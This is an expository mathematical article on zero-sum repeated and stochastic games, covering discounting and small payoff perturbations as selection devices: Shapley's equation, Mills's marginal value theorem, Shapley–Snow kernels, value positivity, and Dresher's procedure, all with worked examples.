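# Vanishing-discount and vanishing-perturbation limits in zero-sum repeated games

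## Zero-sum repeated games and what a vanishing parameter selects

In a zero-sum repeated game, two players meet over a series of stages, and whatever one gains, the other loses. The theory asks how much each player can secure, and by what rule of play. Both questions have clear answers when early stages count for more than late ones. They are harder when only the long run counts, because very different rules may do equally well, and in some games no simple rule does well. Since the 1950s, game theorists have often solved a nearby game instead, in which a small positive number (such as a discount rate or the size of a disturbance to the payoffs) removes the ambiguity, and then let that number tend to zero. If the solutions converge, the limit selects a value and perhaps a strategy, though that strategy may not do well in the original game.

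### Matrix games

The building block is the matrix game. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column without seeing that choice, and player 2 pays player 1 the number in the cell where they meet. Both may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one's own rows or columns, and the payoff is then the expected entry. The value of a matrix M is the amount that player 1 can guarantee and to which player 2 can hold player 1:

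val M = max over x of min over y of x·M·y = min over y of max over x of x·M·y,

where x and y range over the mixed strategies. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, credits John von Neumann with the proof, in 1928, that every finite matrix game has a value and that both players have optimal mixed strategies, meaning strategies that secure it.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
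| T | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

Suppose player 1 plays T with probability p in this game. The expected payoff is 1 + 2p against L and 2 − 2p against R. Both equal 3/2 at p = 1/4, and for any other p, player 2 can choose a column that holds the expected payoff below 3/2. If player 2 plays each column with probability 1/2, both rows yield 3/2. So the value is 3/2, and each player has exactly one optimal strategy.

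Uniqueness fails easily, though.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

Here player 1 secures 1 by playing T, and every mixture of L and R holds player 1's payoff to at most 1. Every mixed strategy of player 2 is therefore optimal, from pure L to pure R. If the top-left entry rises from 1 to 1 + ε, for any ε > 0, the value stays at 1 but R becomes player 2's only optimal strategy.

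A strategy x of player 1 is optimal exactly when its expected payoff against each column is at least the value. This gives one linear inequality per column, so the optimal strategies form a convex set with finitely many corners (a polytope). Raising every entry of a matrix by c raises the value by c, and raising only some entries cannot lower it, so if two matrices differ by at most d in every cell, their values differ by at most d. As the table shows, no such bound holds for the optimal sets.

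### Stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), they were the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game has a finite set of states, and in each state s the players face a matrix of payoffs g(s,i,j). Their actions i and j determine both the current payoff and the probabilities q(s'|s,i,j) of moving to each state s' at the next stage. Each player must therefore weigh the current payoff against the effect on future states. Both players see the state before they act and see both actions afterwards. With a single state, the model reduces to a repeated matrix game. If player 2 has only one action in every state, it reduces to a one-player problem, a Markov decision process.

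A history is the record of all past states and actions together with the present state. A strategy assigns a mixed action to every history. A Markov strategy depends only on the present state and the stage number. A stationary strategy depends only on the present state, so it consists of one mixed action per state. An absorbing state is one that play never leaves, and an absorbing game is a stochastic game in which every state but one is absorbing.

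It remains to say what an infinite stream of payments g_1, g_2, g_3, ... is worth. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, sets out the main possibilities. The n-stage payoff is the expected mean of the first n payments. The λ-discounted payoff is the expectation of

λ g_1 + λ(1−λ) g_2 + λ(1−λ)² g_3 + ...,

so that stage m has weight λ(1−λ)^(m−1), with λ greater than 0 and at most 1. The weights add up to 1, which puts the discounted payoff on the same scale as a single payment. They also have a reading as probabilities. Suppose that after each stage the game stops with chance λ. Then λ(1−λ)^(m−1) is the probability that stage m is the last, and with λ = 0.01 the game lasts 100 stages on average. Shapley's own model was of this stopping kind, with a positive chance of ending at every step, and Vrieze treats discounted games as a special case of it.

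The average payoff, or undiscounted payoff, is the long-run mean, and it takes more care to define because the mean of the first n payments need not converge. Vrieze describes two players who produce alternating runs of the payments 1 and −1, each run much longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the running mean keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly −1. If each player took the upper limit of the mean of their own receipts, both would count 1, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. The usual convention gives player 1 the lower limit, as n grows, of the expected n-stage mean, and player 2 the negative of that number. It also matters whether the expectation is taken before or after the lower limit. In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman gives a one-player example in which a coin toss decides which of two streams with swinging means the player receives. The expected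 mean stays near 1/2, but the lower limit of the mean along each stream is 0.

Throughout, λ is the discount rate, and players are patient when λ is near 0. Notation varies in the literature. Neyman works with the discount factor β = 1 − λ. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, uses the same λ but calls it the discount factor, and warns that economists write δ for 1 − λ. Vrieze starts from an interest rate r, with λ = r/(1+r), and omits the factor λ in front of the discounted sum, which makes every total larger by a factor of 1/λ.

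### Shapley's theorem

The discounted game has a feature that the n-stage game lacks: after one stage, what remains is the same game again, from a new state, scaled down by 1 − λ. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, turned this into an equation. In the present notation, the game with discount rate λ and initial state s has a value v_λ(s), and these values are the only solution of

v_λ(s) = val[λ g(s,i,j) + (1−λ) Σ q(s'|s,i,j) v_λ(s')], one equation for each state s,

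where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. Both players, moreover, have optimal stationary strategies. On the right-hand side stands an ordinary matrix game. Its entries combine the payment of the current stage, with weight λ, and the expected value of the position that comes next, with weight 1 − λ.

Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* gives a one-page proof. It replaces v_λ on the right with any vector w, which has one entry per state, and writes Φ(λ,w) for the resulting vector of values. If two vectors w and w' differ by at most d in every state, then their averages in the continuation terms also differ by at most d. These averages are multiplied by 1−λ, and the payments λg are the same for both vectors, so the matrices differ by at most (1−λ)d in every cell. By the bound for matrix games, their values also differ by at most (1−λ)d. A map that shrinks distances in this way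 is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting vector.

It remains to show that the fixed point w is the value of the infinite game. Let player 1 play, in each state s, a mixed action that is optimal in the matrix game at s. Then, whatever player 2 does and whatever happened before stage m, the expectation of λ g_m + (1−λ) w(s_{m+1}) is at least w(s_m). If we multiply this inequality by (1−λ)^(m−1) and sum over all stages, the term (1−λ)^m w(s_{m+1}) on the left for stage m cancels with the same term on the right for stage m+1. This leaves the expected discounted payoff on the left and w(s_1) on the right, so player 1 guarantees w(s_1) with a stationary strategy. The same argument for player 2 gives the opposite inequality, so w is the value.

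The n-stage game has a similar recursion, with weight 1/n on the first stage and the value v_{n−1} of the shorter game as the continuation. Because the weight changes as the end approaches, this recursion yields Markov strategies that are generally not stationary.

Renault's first example applies the equation to an absorbing game. A star marks a payoff that, once reached, repeats forever whatever the players do.

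| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1* |
| B | 1* | 0* |

Write v for the discounted value. If the players choose T and L, player 1 receives 0 now and the game starts afresh, which is worth (1−λ)v. The other three cells are worth 1, 1 and 0. In the resulting matrix game player 1 should play T with probability 1/(2 − (1−λ)v), and the value of the matrix is that same number. Shapley's equation becomes v = 1/(2 − (1−λ)v), a quadratic whose relevant root is

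v_λ = 1/(1+√λ).

The optimal probability of T is also 1/(1+√λ). At λ = 1/100 both equal 10/11, or about 0.91, and they are within one per cent of 1 only when λ is about 1/10,000 or smaller.

### What is lost at λ = 0

Setting λ = 0 in Shapley's equation to model perfectly patient players gives w(s) = val[Σ q(s'|s,i,j) w(s')], which no longer contains the payoffs. The factor 1 − λ is now 1, so the map is no longer guaranteed to be a contraction, and the equation can have more than one solution. In a game with one state, every number solves it.

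The problem is equally severe in games with nontrivial dynamics. In *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sorin points out that any limit of discounted values must solve the equation at zero, but this condition is too weak to identify the limit. The example is the absorbing game below, with b between 0 and 1.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | a | 0* |
| B | 1* | b |

At λ = 0, substituting a guess c for the value gives a matrix with rows (c, 0) and (1, c). Every c between 0 and 1 is a solution, because the bottom row guarantees at least c and the right-hand column concedes at most c. For every positive λ, however, the value v_λ is b. Player 1 can guarantee b by playing B at every stage, which yields either b or an absorbing 1, and player 2 can concede no more than b by playing R at every stage, which yields either an absorbing 0 or b. The limit is therefore also b. The equation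 at λ = 0 does not depend on the payments, so b can be recovered only by taking the limit from positive λ.

As the proof above shows, repeated application of Φ can converge more slowly as λ falls. Shrinking an initial error to a hundredth of its size may take about 44 rounds at λ = 0.1, about 460 at λ = 0.01 and about 4,600 at λ = 0.001. Sorin's version of the theorem also allows for small mistakes in strategy. If player 1 is within ε of optimal in each matrix game, the stationary strategy is within ε/λ of optimal in the whole game. For fixed ε, that guarantee becomes useless as λ tends to 0.

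### Selection, and three separate questions

Letting the discount rate tend to zero can also select among strategies with the same long-run average payoff. In the simplest case, one player chooses once between option A, which yields the payments 2, 1, 1, 1, ..., and option B, which yields 1, 1, 1, 1, .... Over n stages the mean is 1 + 1/n for A and 1 for B, so both have a long-run average of 1 and both are optimal. A stream that began with a loss of a million and then paid 1 forever would also be optimal. With discount rate λ, A is worth 2λ + (1−λ) = 1 + λ and B is worth 1. A is therefore the only optimal choice for every positive λ, and the limit selects it even though its advantage, λ, tends to zero.

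The strategy selected in the limit may depend on which nearby game one solves. Renault gives a one-player example with payoffs of 0 and 1 in which alternating between two states is optimal for every sufficiently small λ. When the last stage is known, the player does better to leave this cycle three or four stages before the end, and no single strategy is optimal in all long n-stage games.

The method depends on three separate questions, which are easy to miss in the choice between A and B because all three have favorable answers there. The first is whether the value v_λ converges as λ tends to 0. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that it does for finite stochastic games, though the contraction argument does not imply this.

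With finitely many states and actions, the set of stationary strategies is closed and bounded, so optimal stationary strategies converge along some sequence of discount rates λ tending to 0. The limit may depend on the sequence and, if there are several optimal strategies at each λ, on which one is chosen.

Sorin notes in his survey of the basic tools that limits of optimal strategies are often not optimal at parameter zero, under the average payoff. Renault's first example is such a case. As λ tends to 0, the value 1/(1+√λ) and the optimal probability of T both tend to 1, so the limit strategy is to play T at every stage. Against an opponent who always plays L, that strategy earns 0 forever. Player 1 can instead secure a long-run average of at least 1 − ε by playing B with a small fixed probability ε at each stage.

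## Small changes to the payoffs of a matrix game, 1956 to today

In Renault's absorbing game, the limit of optimal strategies is a bad strategy. This cannot happen in a matrix game that the players meet only once. Take a matrix M0 of payoffs, a second matrix M1 of the same size, and the family of games

M(ε) = M0 + εM1

as ε falls to 0. M0 is the original game and M1 fixes the direction of the disturbance. For the game with entries 1, 1, 1 and 0, where raising the top-left entry left R as player 2's only optimal strategy, M1 has a 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere.

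### Limits of optimal strategies are optimal

If no entry of M1 exceeds c in absolute value, then M(ε) and M0 differ by at most εc in every cell, and their values also differ by at most εc. The value of M(ε) therefore converges to v0 = val M0 as ε goes to 0.

Let x_n be optimal for player 1 in M(ε_n), where ε_n tends to 0, and suppose that x_n converges to x. The expected payoff of x_n against each column j in M(ε_n) is then at least val M(ε_n). As n grows, this payoff tends to the payoff of x against j in M0, and val M(ε_n) tends to v0. The inequality is weak, so it still holds in the limit. Therefore x secures v0 against every column and is optimal in M0. As with stationary strategies, such limits always exist along some sequence.

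The argument works because the payoff depends continuously on the strategies and ε together. The payoff in Renault's game is not continuous in this way. If player 2 always plays L, the optimal strategy for discount rate λ earns 1/(1+√λ), which is close to 1 when λ is small, while the limit strategy earns 0.

A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Its optimal value can jump when its coefficients change slightly, as *Value-Positivity for Matrix Games* (Chatterjee, Oliu-Barton and Saona, 2024) points out. One example is the problem of maximising z subject to z ≤ 2 and εz ≤ ε. The maximum is 1 for every positive ε, but it is 2 at ε = 0, where the second constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0. The value of a matrix game does not jump in this way, because changing the payoffs leaves the set of mixed strategies unchanged.

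The converse of the closedness result is false, since an optimal strategy of M0 need not be a limit of optimal strategies of M(ε). In the game with entries 1, 1, 1 and 0, every mixture of L and R is optimal at ε = 0, but only R is such a limit. If a player has only one optimal strategy in M0, that player's optimal strategies in M(ε) all converge to it, whatever M1 is.

Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, shows how often players have more than one optimal strategy when the payoffs are random. If the entries of an n×n matrix, with n at least 2, are drawn independently from one distribution, both players have unique optimal strategies with probability 1 exactly when no single number has positive probability. If the entries are 1 or −1 with equal chance, at least one player has several optimal strategies in 14 of the 16 possible 2×2 games. The probability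 of such a game falls exponentially as n grows, for this distribution and any other fixed symmetric distribution with finite positive variance.

### Mills's theorem

How fast does the value begin to move? Oliver Gross, in a five-page RAND memorandum, *The derivatives of the value of a game* (1954), answered this for a change in a single payoff. He proved that the value has a right-hand and a left-hand derivative with respect to that entry, and that the optimal strategies determine both. Harlan Mills treated arbitrary directions M1 in 1956. The marginal value is the limit of

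(val M(ε) − v0)/ε

as ε falls to 0. Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024), in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*, who extend the idea to stochastic games, put Mills's result in one sentence: the marginal value is the value of the game M1 when both players may use only strategies that are optimal in M0. If X0 and Y0 are the sets of optimal strategies of the two players in M0, then

marginal value = D = max over x in X0 of min over y in Y0 of x·M1·y.

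The maximum and the minimum can be taken in either order, because X0 and Y0 are polytopes and the payoff is linear in each strategy.

The proof needs little beyond the closedness result. Let x_ε be optimal for player 1 in M(ε), and let y be any strategy in Y0. Since x_ε secures the value of M(ε), and y holds player 1 to v0 in M0,

val M(ε) ≤ x_ε·M0·y + ε x_ε·M1·y ≤ v0 + ε x_ε·M1·y.

Subtracting v0 and dividing by ε shows that the rate of change is at most x_ε·M1·y for every y in Y0. Let ε fall to 0 along a sequence for which x_ε converges to some x. By closedness, x lies in X0, so in the limit the rate is at most the smallest x·M1·y over y in Y0, which is at most D. The same steps with the players exchanged show that the rate is at least D in the limit, so the marginal value exists and equals D.

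The inequalities also narrow down the limit strategies. The rate tends to D and is at most what x guarantees in the restricted game, so x must guarantee D there. Every limit of optimal strategies is therefore optimal in M0 and, among the strategies optimal in M0, also optimal in M1. If player 1 has only one optimal strategy in the restricted game, all of player 1's optimal strategies in M(ε) converge to it.

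D has an explicit form in Gross's case, where only the entry in row i and column j changes. If the entry rises, D is the largest probability of row i in X0 times the smallest probability of column j in Y0. If the entry falls, the value drops at a rate equal to the smallest probability of row i in X0 times the largest probability of column j in Y0. In the game with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), player 1 must play T, while player 2 may play L with any probability from 0 to 1. Raising the top-left entry has no effect on the value, while lowering it reduces the value at rate 1. The two derivatives differ because player 2 shifts to whichever column now has the lower payoff against T.

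Mills also reduced the calculation of D to a linear program of about twice the size of the original one. To see where the doubling comes from, subtract v0 from every entry of M0, so that v0 = 0. For a given x, player 2's choice of y in Y0 is itself a linear program. One can replace it by its dual, as Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, does for games with constrained strategies in general. The result is a single program for player 1. It chooses a mixed strategy x and a vector u of nonnegative numbers, and it maximises a number z subject to

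x·M0 ≥ 0 and x·M1 + u·M0 ≥ z in every column.

The vector u can be read as a correction to x. If player 1 uses x + εu, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, the payoff against each column is at least εz, up to terms of order ε².

A game from Chatterjee and colleagues shows the correction at work.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2ε | −ε |
| B | −1 | 1 |

At ε = 0, the value is 0, T is player 1's only optimal strategy, and player 2 must play L with probability at least 1/2. Row T of M1 gives 2 against L and −1 against R, so player 2 does best to play L with probability exactly 1/2, and D = 1/2. In the linear program, u puts weight 3/2 on B, which lowers player 1's first-order payoff against L from 2 to 1/2 and raises it against R from −1 to 1/2. The exact optimal probability of B is 3ε/(2+3ε), which is about 3ε/2 for small ε, in agreement with u. Player 1 therefore uses B when ε is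 small and positive, although no optimal strategy of M0 does, and the probability of B tends to 0 as ε does.

Rosenberg and Sorin (2001), in *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, extended Mills's theorem to games with infinitely many actions, under continuity conditions, and applied it to Shapley's equation, where the perturbation is the discount rate λ. For a guess f at the values, each matrix in the equation has the form M0 + λM1, where M0 is the expected continuation Σqf and M1 is the stage payoff g minus M0. Both players must play optimally with regard to the transitions and then, as Sorin describes it, optimise the current reward under that constraint.

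This resolves the ambiguity in Sorin's absorbing game with payoffs a, 0*, 1* and b, where every c between 0 and 1 solves the equation at λ = 0. For c strictly between 0 and 1, the only optimal actions in the matrix with rows (c, 0) and (1, c) are B and R, so the restricted game has a single cell, with payoff b − c. If c is below b, then for small λ the right-hand side of Shapley's equation, evaluated at c, is larger than c. Since the right-hand side never falls when the guess rises, v_λ must be at least c. If c is above b, the same argument shows that v_λ is at most c for small λ. The only possible limit of v_λ is therefore b.

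### A 4×4 game in which the sign of the disturbance decides

Zhou gives an example in which the value never moves and only the strategies react to the disturbance t.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | t | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −t | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that exchanging rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. The two players then face the same problem, and as Raghavan proves, the value of such a game is 0 and both have the same optimal strategies. It is enough to find those of player 2. A strategy (q1, q2, q3, q4) is optimal exactly when no row earns player 1 more than 0, which gives four conditions:

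tq2 − q3 + 2q4 ≤ 0, −tq1 + 2q3 − q4 ≤ 0, q1 ≤ 2q2 and q2 ≤ 2q1.

At t = 0, the conditions from rows 1 and 2 are 2q4 ≤ q3 and 2q3 ≤ q4, so q3 = q4 = 0. The optimal strategies are therefore (s, 1−s, 0, 0), where the remaining conditions require 1/3 ≤ s ≤ 2/3.

Now let t be positive. Twice the condition from row 1 plus the condition from row 2 gives

t(2q2 − q1) + 3q4 ≤ 0.

Neither term on the left can be negative, because q1 ≤ 2q2. Both must vanish, so q4 = 0 and q1 = 2q2. The conditions from rows 1 and 2 then become q3 ≥ tq2 and q3 ≤ tq2. Only one strategy remains,

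(2, 1, t, 0)/(3+t),

and as t falls to 0 it tends to (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0). With t = 0.001 it is already about (0.6664, 0.3332, 0.0003, 0). If t is negative, exchanging action 1 with action 2 and action 3 with action 4 turns the game into the one with −t. The only optimal strategy is then (1, 2, 0, |t|)/(3+|t|), which tends to (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). An arbitrarily small change in two payoffs thus moves the optimal strategy from one end of the interval to the other.

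Mills's restricted game leads to the same choice with much less work. For positive t, the matrix M1 has 1 in row 1, column 2, and −1 in row 2, column 1. Let player 1 use (s, 1−s, 0, 0) and player 2 use (r, 1−r, 0, 0), both optimal at t = 0. The payoff in M1 is

s(1−r) − (1−s)r = s − r.

Player 1 maximizes s and player 2 maximizes r, so both choose 2/3. The marginal value is 0 because the value is always 0. Reversing the sign of t makes the payoff r − s, and both players choose 1/3. At positive t, playing action 3 with probability t/(3+t) is what makes the strategy optimal. This probability vanishes in the limit and does not appear in the restricted game.

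Zhou uses this example to warn about a method of proof. To study how many actions the players use in a large random game whose payoffs can tie, Zhou adds a little continuous noise to every cell, which makes the optimal strategies unique, and then lets the noise vanish. The value changes by at most the size of the noise, but the number of actions played with positive probability can jump, as it does here from two to three. Zhou therefore shows separately that the noise changes this number by at most a constant, except with exponentially small probability.

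### Shapley–Snow kernels

Mills's theorem settles the limit strategy only when the restricted game has a unique solution. To show that a convergent choice of optimal strategies exists in general, one needs more detail about how the solution of a matrix game depends on its entries. Lloyd Shapley and R. N. Snow supplied it in 1950. They proved that one can compute the value, and a pair of optimal strategies, from some square submatrix B, now known as a Shapley–Snow kernel. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Patience of Matrix Games*, state the formulas in a form that also covers games of value 0. The cofactor of an entry is the determinant that remains after one deletes its row and column, with a sign that alternates as on a chessboard (for a 1×1 matrix it is 1). If C is the sum of all cofactors of B, then

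- the value is det B / C,
- player 1 plays row i with probability (sum of the cofactors in row i) / C,
- player 2 plays column j with probability (sum of the cofactors in column j) / C,

and rows and columns outside B have probability 0. In the game with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), the kernel is the whole matrix. Its determinant is 6 and its cofactors are 2, −1, 0 and 3, which add up to 4. The value is 6/4 = 3/2 and player 1 plays T with probability (2−1)/4 = 1/4, as found before by equalising the payoffs.

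The formulas come from the corners of the optimal sets. Raghavan's proof assumes without loss of generality that the value is not 0, since one can add a constant to every entry. At a corner x of the set of player 1's optimal strategies, x earns exactly the value against certain columns. These equations determine x, because otherwise player 1 could move x slightly in some direction or its opposite and remain optimal, and x would lie in the middle of a segment of optimal strategies, not at a corner. The same argument for player 2 leads to a nonsingular square matrix, and Cramer's rule, which solves linear equations by determinants, gives the ratios above.

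The formulas apply to the 4×4 game. For positive t, the kernel consists of actions 1, 2 and 3 of both players. Its determinant is 0, and the cofactor in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th numbers in the list 2, 1, t. The cofactors add up to (3+t)², and those in row 1 add up to 2(3+t), so action 1 has probability 2/(3+t). For negative t, the same formula would give action 3 a negative probability, so the kernel must change to actions 1, 2 and 4.

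A kernel of M0 may thus stop being one as soon as ε is positive. *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) points out that, if the value is not 0, one can choose a kernel in which every optimal strategy gives every action a positive probability, and that the formula for the value of this submatrix then still holds after small changes to its entries. However, the formula may no longer give the value of the full game. In the game with entries 1, 1, 1 and 0, the single cell in row T and column L is such a kernel at ε = 0. When its entry rises to 1+ε, the value of the one-cell game also rises to 1+ε, but the value of the full game stays at 1 because player 2 switches to R.

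Once ε is positive and small enough, however, no further switching is necessary if the entries of M(ε) are polynomials in ε. An m×m matrix has at most (2^m − 1)² pairs of a nonempty set of rows and a nonempty set of columns. A pair is a kernel at ε if it meets finitely many conditions: C is not 0, the probabilities are not negative, and the two strategies secure the value against all the rows and columns of the full matrix. Once the denominators are cleared, each condition depends on the sign of a polynomial in ε. A polynomial that is not identically 0 has finitely many roots, so for some positive ε*, none of the signs changes between 0 and ε*. By the theorem of Shapley and Snow, at least one pair is a kernel at ε*/2, and the same pair is then a kernel for every ε between 0 and ε*.

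On this interval, the value and one optimal strategy for each player are therefore ratios of polynomials in ε. Near 0, such a ratio behaves like a constant times an integer power of ε. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the power can't be negative and each probability converges. The limiting strategy is optimal in M0 because the optimality inequalities are preserved in the limit. If M(ε) has several optimal strategies for every small ε, another kernel may lead to another limit, and the strategy of a player who keeps changing kernels as ε falls may not converge.

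Convergence can fail even with unique optimal strategies if the disturbance oscillates. In the 4×4 game with t = ε sin(1/ε), the payoffs converge as ε falls to 0, but t changes sign infinitely often. The optimal strategy is close to (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) when t is positive and (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) when t is negative, so it has no limit. Both points are optimal at t = 0, as closedness requires. The claim that the signs settle below some ε* fails because t has roots arbitrarily close to 0.

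Kernels also limit how small the probabilities in an optimal strategy need to be. Hansen and colleagues show that in an n×n game with payoffs −1, 0 and 1, each player has an optimal strategy whose nonzero probabilities are all at least (n+1)^(−(n+1)/2), because the determinants in the formulas are whole numbers of bounded size. For n = 10 this bound is about 2 in a million. No single positive lower bound holds for all the games M(ε), as the probabilities 3ε/(2+3ε) and t/(3+t) show.

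### Value positivity

An optimal strategy of M0, and therefore any limit strategy, guarantees at least v0 − εc in M(ε), where c is again the largest absolute entry of M1. Chatterjee and colleagues study the stronger requirement that player 1 lose nothing. They allow polynomial disturbances M0 + εM1 + ... + ε^K M_K and subtract v0 from every entry, so that v0 = 0. The game is value positive if val M(ε) ≥ 0 for every sufficiently small ε, which means player 1 can still secure the original value, but perhaps with a different strategy for each ε. It is uniformly value positive if one fixed strategy guarantees at least 0 for every sufficiently small ε. They apply both notions to stochastic games, with the discount rate as ε.

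A fixed strategy that guarantees the original value need not be optimal for positive ε. For example, if T always yields 0 and B always yields ε, then T guarantees the original value of 0, but B guarantees ε.

Uniform value positivity implies value positivity, which implies that the marginal value is at least 0. A strictly positive marginal value also implies value positivity. Chatterjee and colleagues use 2×2 games to show that the converse of each implication is false and that Mills's theorem is not enough to determine whether value positivity or uniform value positivity holds.

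| Row T | Row B | Optimal probability of T | Value | Marginal value | Value positive | Uniformly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+ε, −1−3ε | −1, 1+2ε | (1+ε)/(2+3ε) | ε²/(2+3ε) | 0 | yes | no |
| 1+ε, −1+ε | −1, 1−2ε | (1−ε)/(2−ε) | −ε²/(2−ε) | 0 | no | no |
| 2ε, −ε | −1, 1 | 2/(2+3ε) | ε/(2+3ε) | 1/2 | yes | no |

The games with values ε²/(2+3ε) and −ε²/(2−ε) have the same unperturbed matrix M0 and the same marginal value, but player 1 gains from the first perturbation and loses from the second. The two values first differ in the ε² term, although the matrix entries are linear in ε. For linear perturbations of m×m games, the first term that determines whether player 1 gains or loses can be of order as high as m.

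The game with value ε²/(2+3ε) also shows why a limit strategy can fail the uniform requirement. The limit strategy plays each row with probability 1/2, which is the only optimal choice at ε = 0. For any positive ε, it earns −ε/2 if player 2 plays R, which is below the original value even though the game's value has risen. Any other fixed strategy is worse because it loses a fixed amount at ε = 0. In the game with value ε/(2+3ε), playing T alone earns −ε against R, and playing B with any fixed positive probability leads to a loss against L once ε is small enough.

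Chatterjee and colleagues give algorithms for both properties that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the length of the input. To test value positivity, it suffices to compute the value at a single point. Suppose that the matrices M0, ..., M_K are m×m and have whole-number entries of absolute value at most B. The threshold is

ε0 = (2m⁵K²B)^(−11m²K).

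Between 0 and ε0 the value is a single ratio of polynomials and does not change sign, so the sign of val M(ε0) is the sign of the value for every smaller positive ε. This holds because a polynomial with integer coefficients cannot have a positive root too close to 0, and classical bounds limit how close a root can be, given the degree and the size of the coefficients. For the game with value ε²/(2+3ε), where m = 2, K = 1 and B = 3, the threshold ε0 is 192^(−44), or about 3 × 10^(−101). Ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round 1+ε0 to 1, which removes the perturbation. Exact fractions can represent ε0 with about a hundred digits, and the number of digits grows only polynomially with m and K.

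The algorithm finds the formula for the value on this interval by computing the value at 2mK+1 points: ε0, ε0/2, ε0/3 and so on. The formula's numerator and denominator have degree at most mK, so these values determine it, and solving linear equations gives the coefficients. To find a formula for an optimal strategy, the algorithm first finds a kernel at ε0, then solves the game on that kernel at the same points and fits a ratio of polynomials to each probability. Without a fixed kernel, the computed strategies might belong to different branches, and no single formula would fit them all.

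Uniform value positivity needs a different method, because the same strategy x must work for a whole range of ε. Against each column, the payoff of x is a polynomial in ε, and its sign near 0 is the sign of its first nonzero coefficient. In every column, a suitable x must make either that coefficient positive or the payoff identically 0. The algorithm takes each column in turn, starting with the coefficient of order 0, and uses a linear program to maximise the current coefficient while keeping all coefficients examined so far at 0 or above. If the maximum is positive, the algorithm goes on to the next column. If the maximum is 0, every suitable strategy must make this coefficient 0, and the algorithm moves to the next order in the same column. If the constraints become contradictory, no suitable strategy exists and the algorithm stops. If it gets through every column, the average of the solutions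 found is a suitable strategy. The algorithm solves at most (K+1)m² linear programs.

In the game with value ε²/(2+3ε), let p be the probability of T. The coefficients of order 0 are 2p − 1 against L and 1 − 2p against R. Both are at least 0 only if p = 1/2, which makes them both 0. The coefficients of order 1 are then p = 1/2 against L and 2 − 5p = −1/2 against R, so no fixed p guarantees a payoff of at least 0 for all small ε > 0. The same procedure works if other functions replace the powers of ε, provided that each is negligible compared with the one before it as ε falls to 0. Fractional powers, as in the sequence √ε, ε, ε√ε, meet this condition.

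## Small mistakes and entropy penalties as perturbations, from 1961

One can perturb a matrix game by changing what the players do or what they aim for, rather than the payoffs. The limiting strategy can depend heavily on the choice of perturbation, as the following game shows.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The value is 0. Player 2 must play L, because any chance of R gives player 1 a positive payoff from B. Player 1 secures 0 with T, B or any mixture of the two, so all of player 1's strategies are optimal.

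Such a matrix can come from a sequential game in which player 2 either ends the game with a payoff of 0 (L) or lets player 1 choose between payoffs of 0 and 1 (R). T is then player 1's plan to choose 0 over 1 if player 2 plays R, which player 2 has no reason to do.

### Dresher's procedure

By 1950, game theorists at the RAND Corporation were looking for a way to rule out such plans. McKinsey (1950), in *"Best" Strategies*, calls an optimal strategy best if no other strategy does at least as well against every column and better against at least one. In the game above, only B is best. McKinsey proved that every finite game has a best strategy, which can be found by keeping the optimal strategies that earn the most against column 1, then the ones among these that earn the most against column 2, and so on. A game with infinitely many rows may have none. If player 1 names a positive integer i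 and receives 0 against L and i/(i+1) against R, every strategy is optimal, but adding 1 to every choice raises the payoff against R.

A finite game may also have many best strategies. In *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a variant of matching pennies in which Bob either hides a penny or only pretends to. If he hides one, Alice wins it by guessing which side is up.

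| | Heads | Tails | Pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bob's only optimal strategy is to pretend, and the value of the game is 0. All of Alice's strategies are optimal, and all are also best in McKinsey's sense, because any gain against heads is offset by an equal loss against tails.

Melvin Dresher, a RAND mathematician, proposed a sharper rule in *Games of Strategy*, a 1961 book that RAND reissued in 2007. Miltersen and Sørensen give it in the wording of the game theorist Eric van Damme. For player 1, the steps are:

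1. Find all of player 1's optimal strategies. If they all earn the same against each column, stop.
2. Delete every column that player 2 plays with positive probability in some optimal strategy. The remaining columns are player 2's possible mistakes.
3. Form a new matrix game in which the rows are the corners of player 1's optimal set and the columns are the mistakes, and return to step 1.

Player 1 thus maximises the smallest gain from a mistake, without giving up any of the value. A column counts as a mistake exactly when some optimal strategy of player 1 earns more than the value against it. If no mistakes remain, player 1's remaining strategies all earn the same, and the procedure stops.

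In the game with rows T and B, the only mistake is R. The new game has one column, with entries 0 for T and 1 for B, so player 1 chooses B. In the penny game, the mistakes are heads and tails, so Alice faces ordinary matching pennies. She guesses each side with probability 1/2 and gains 1/2 on average.

The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the matrix. Miltersen and Sørensen avoid listing them by keeping the original rows and carrying forward the linear inequalities that define the remaining strategies. In each round, one linear program finds the value against the remaining mistakes, and another finds the columns that player 1 can still exploit. Each round removes at least one column, so the method needs at most two linear programs per column and runs in polynomial time.

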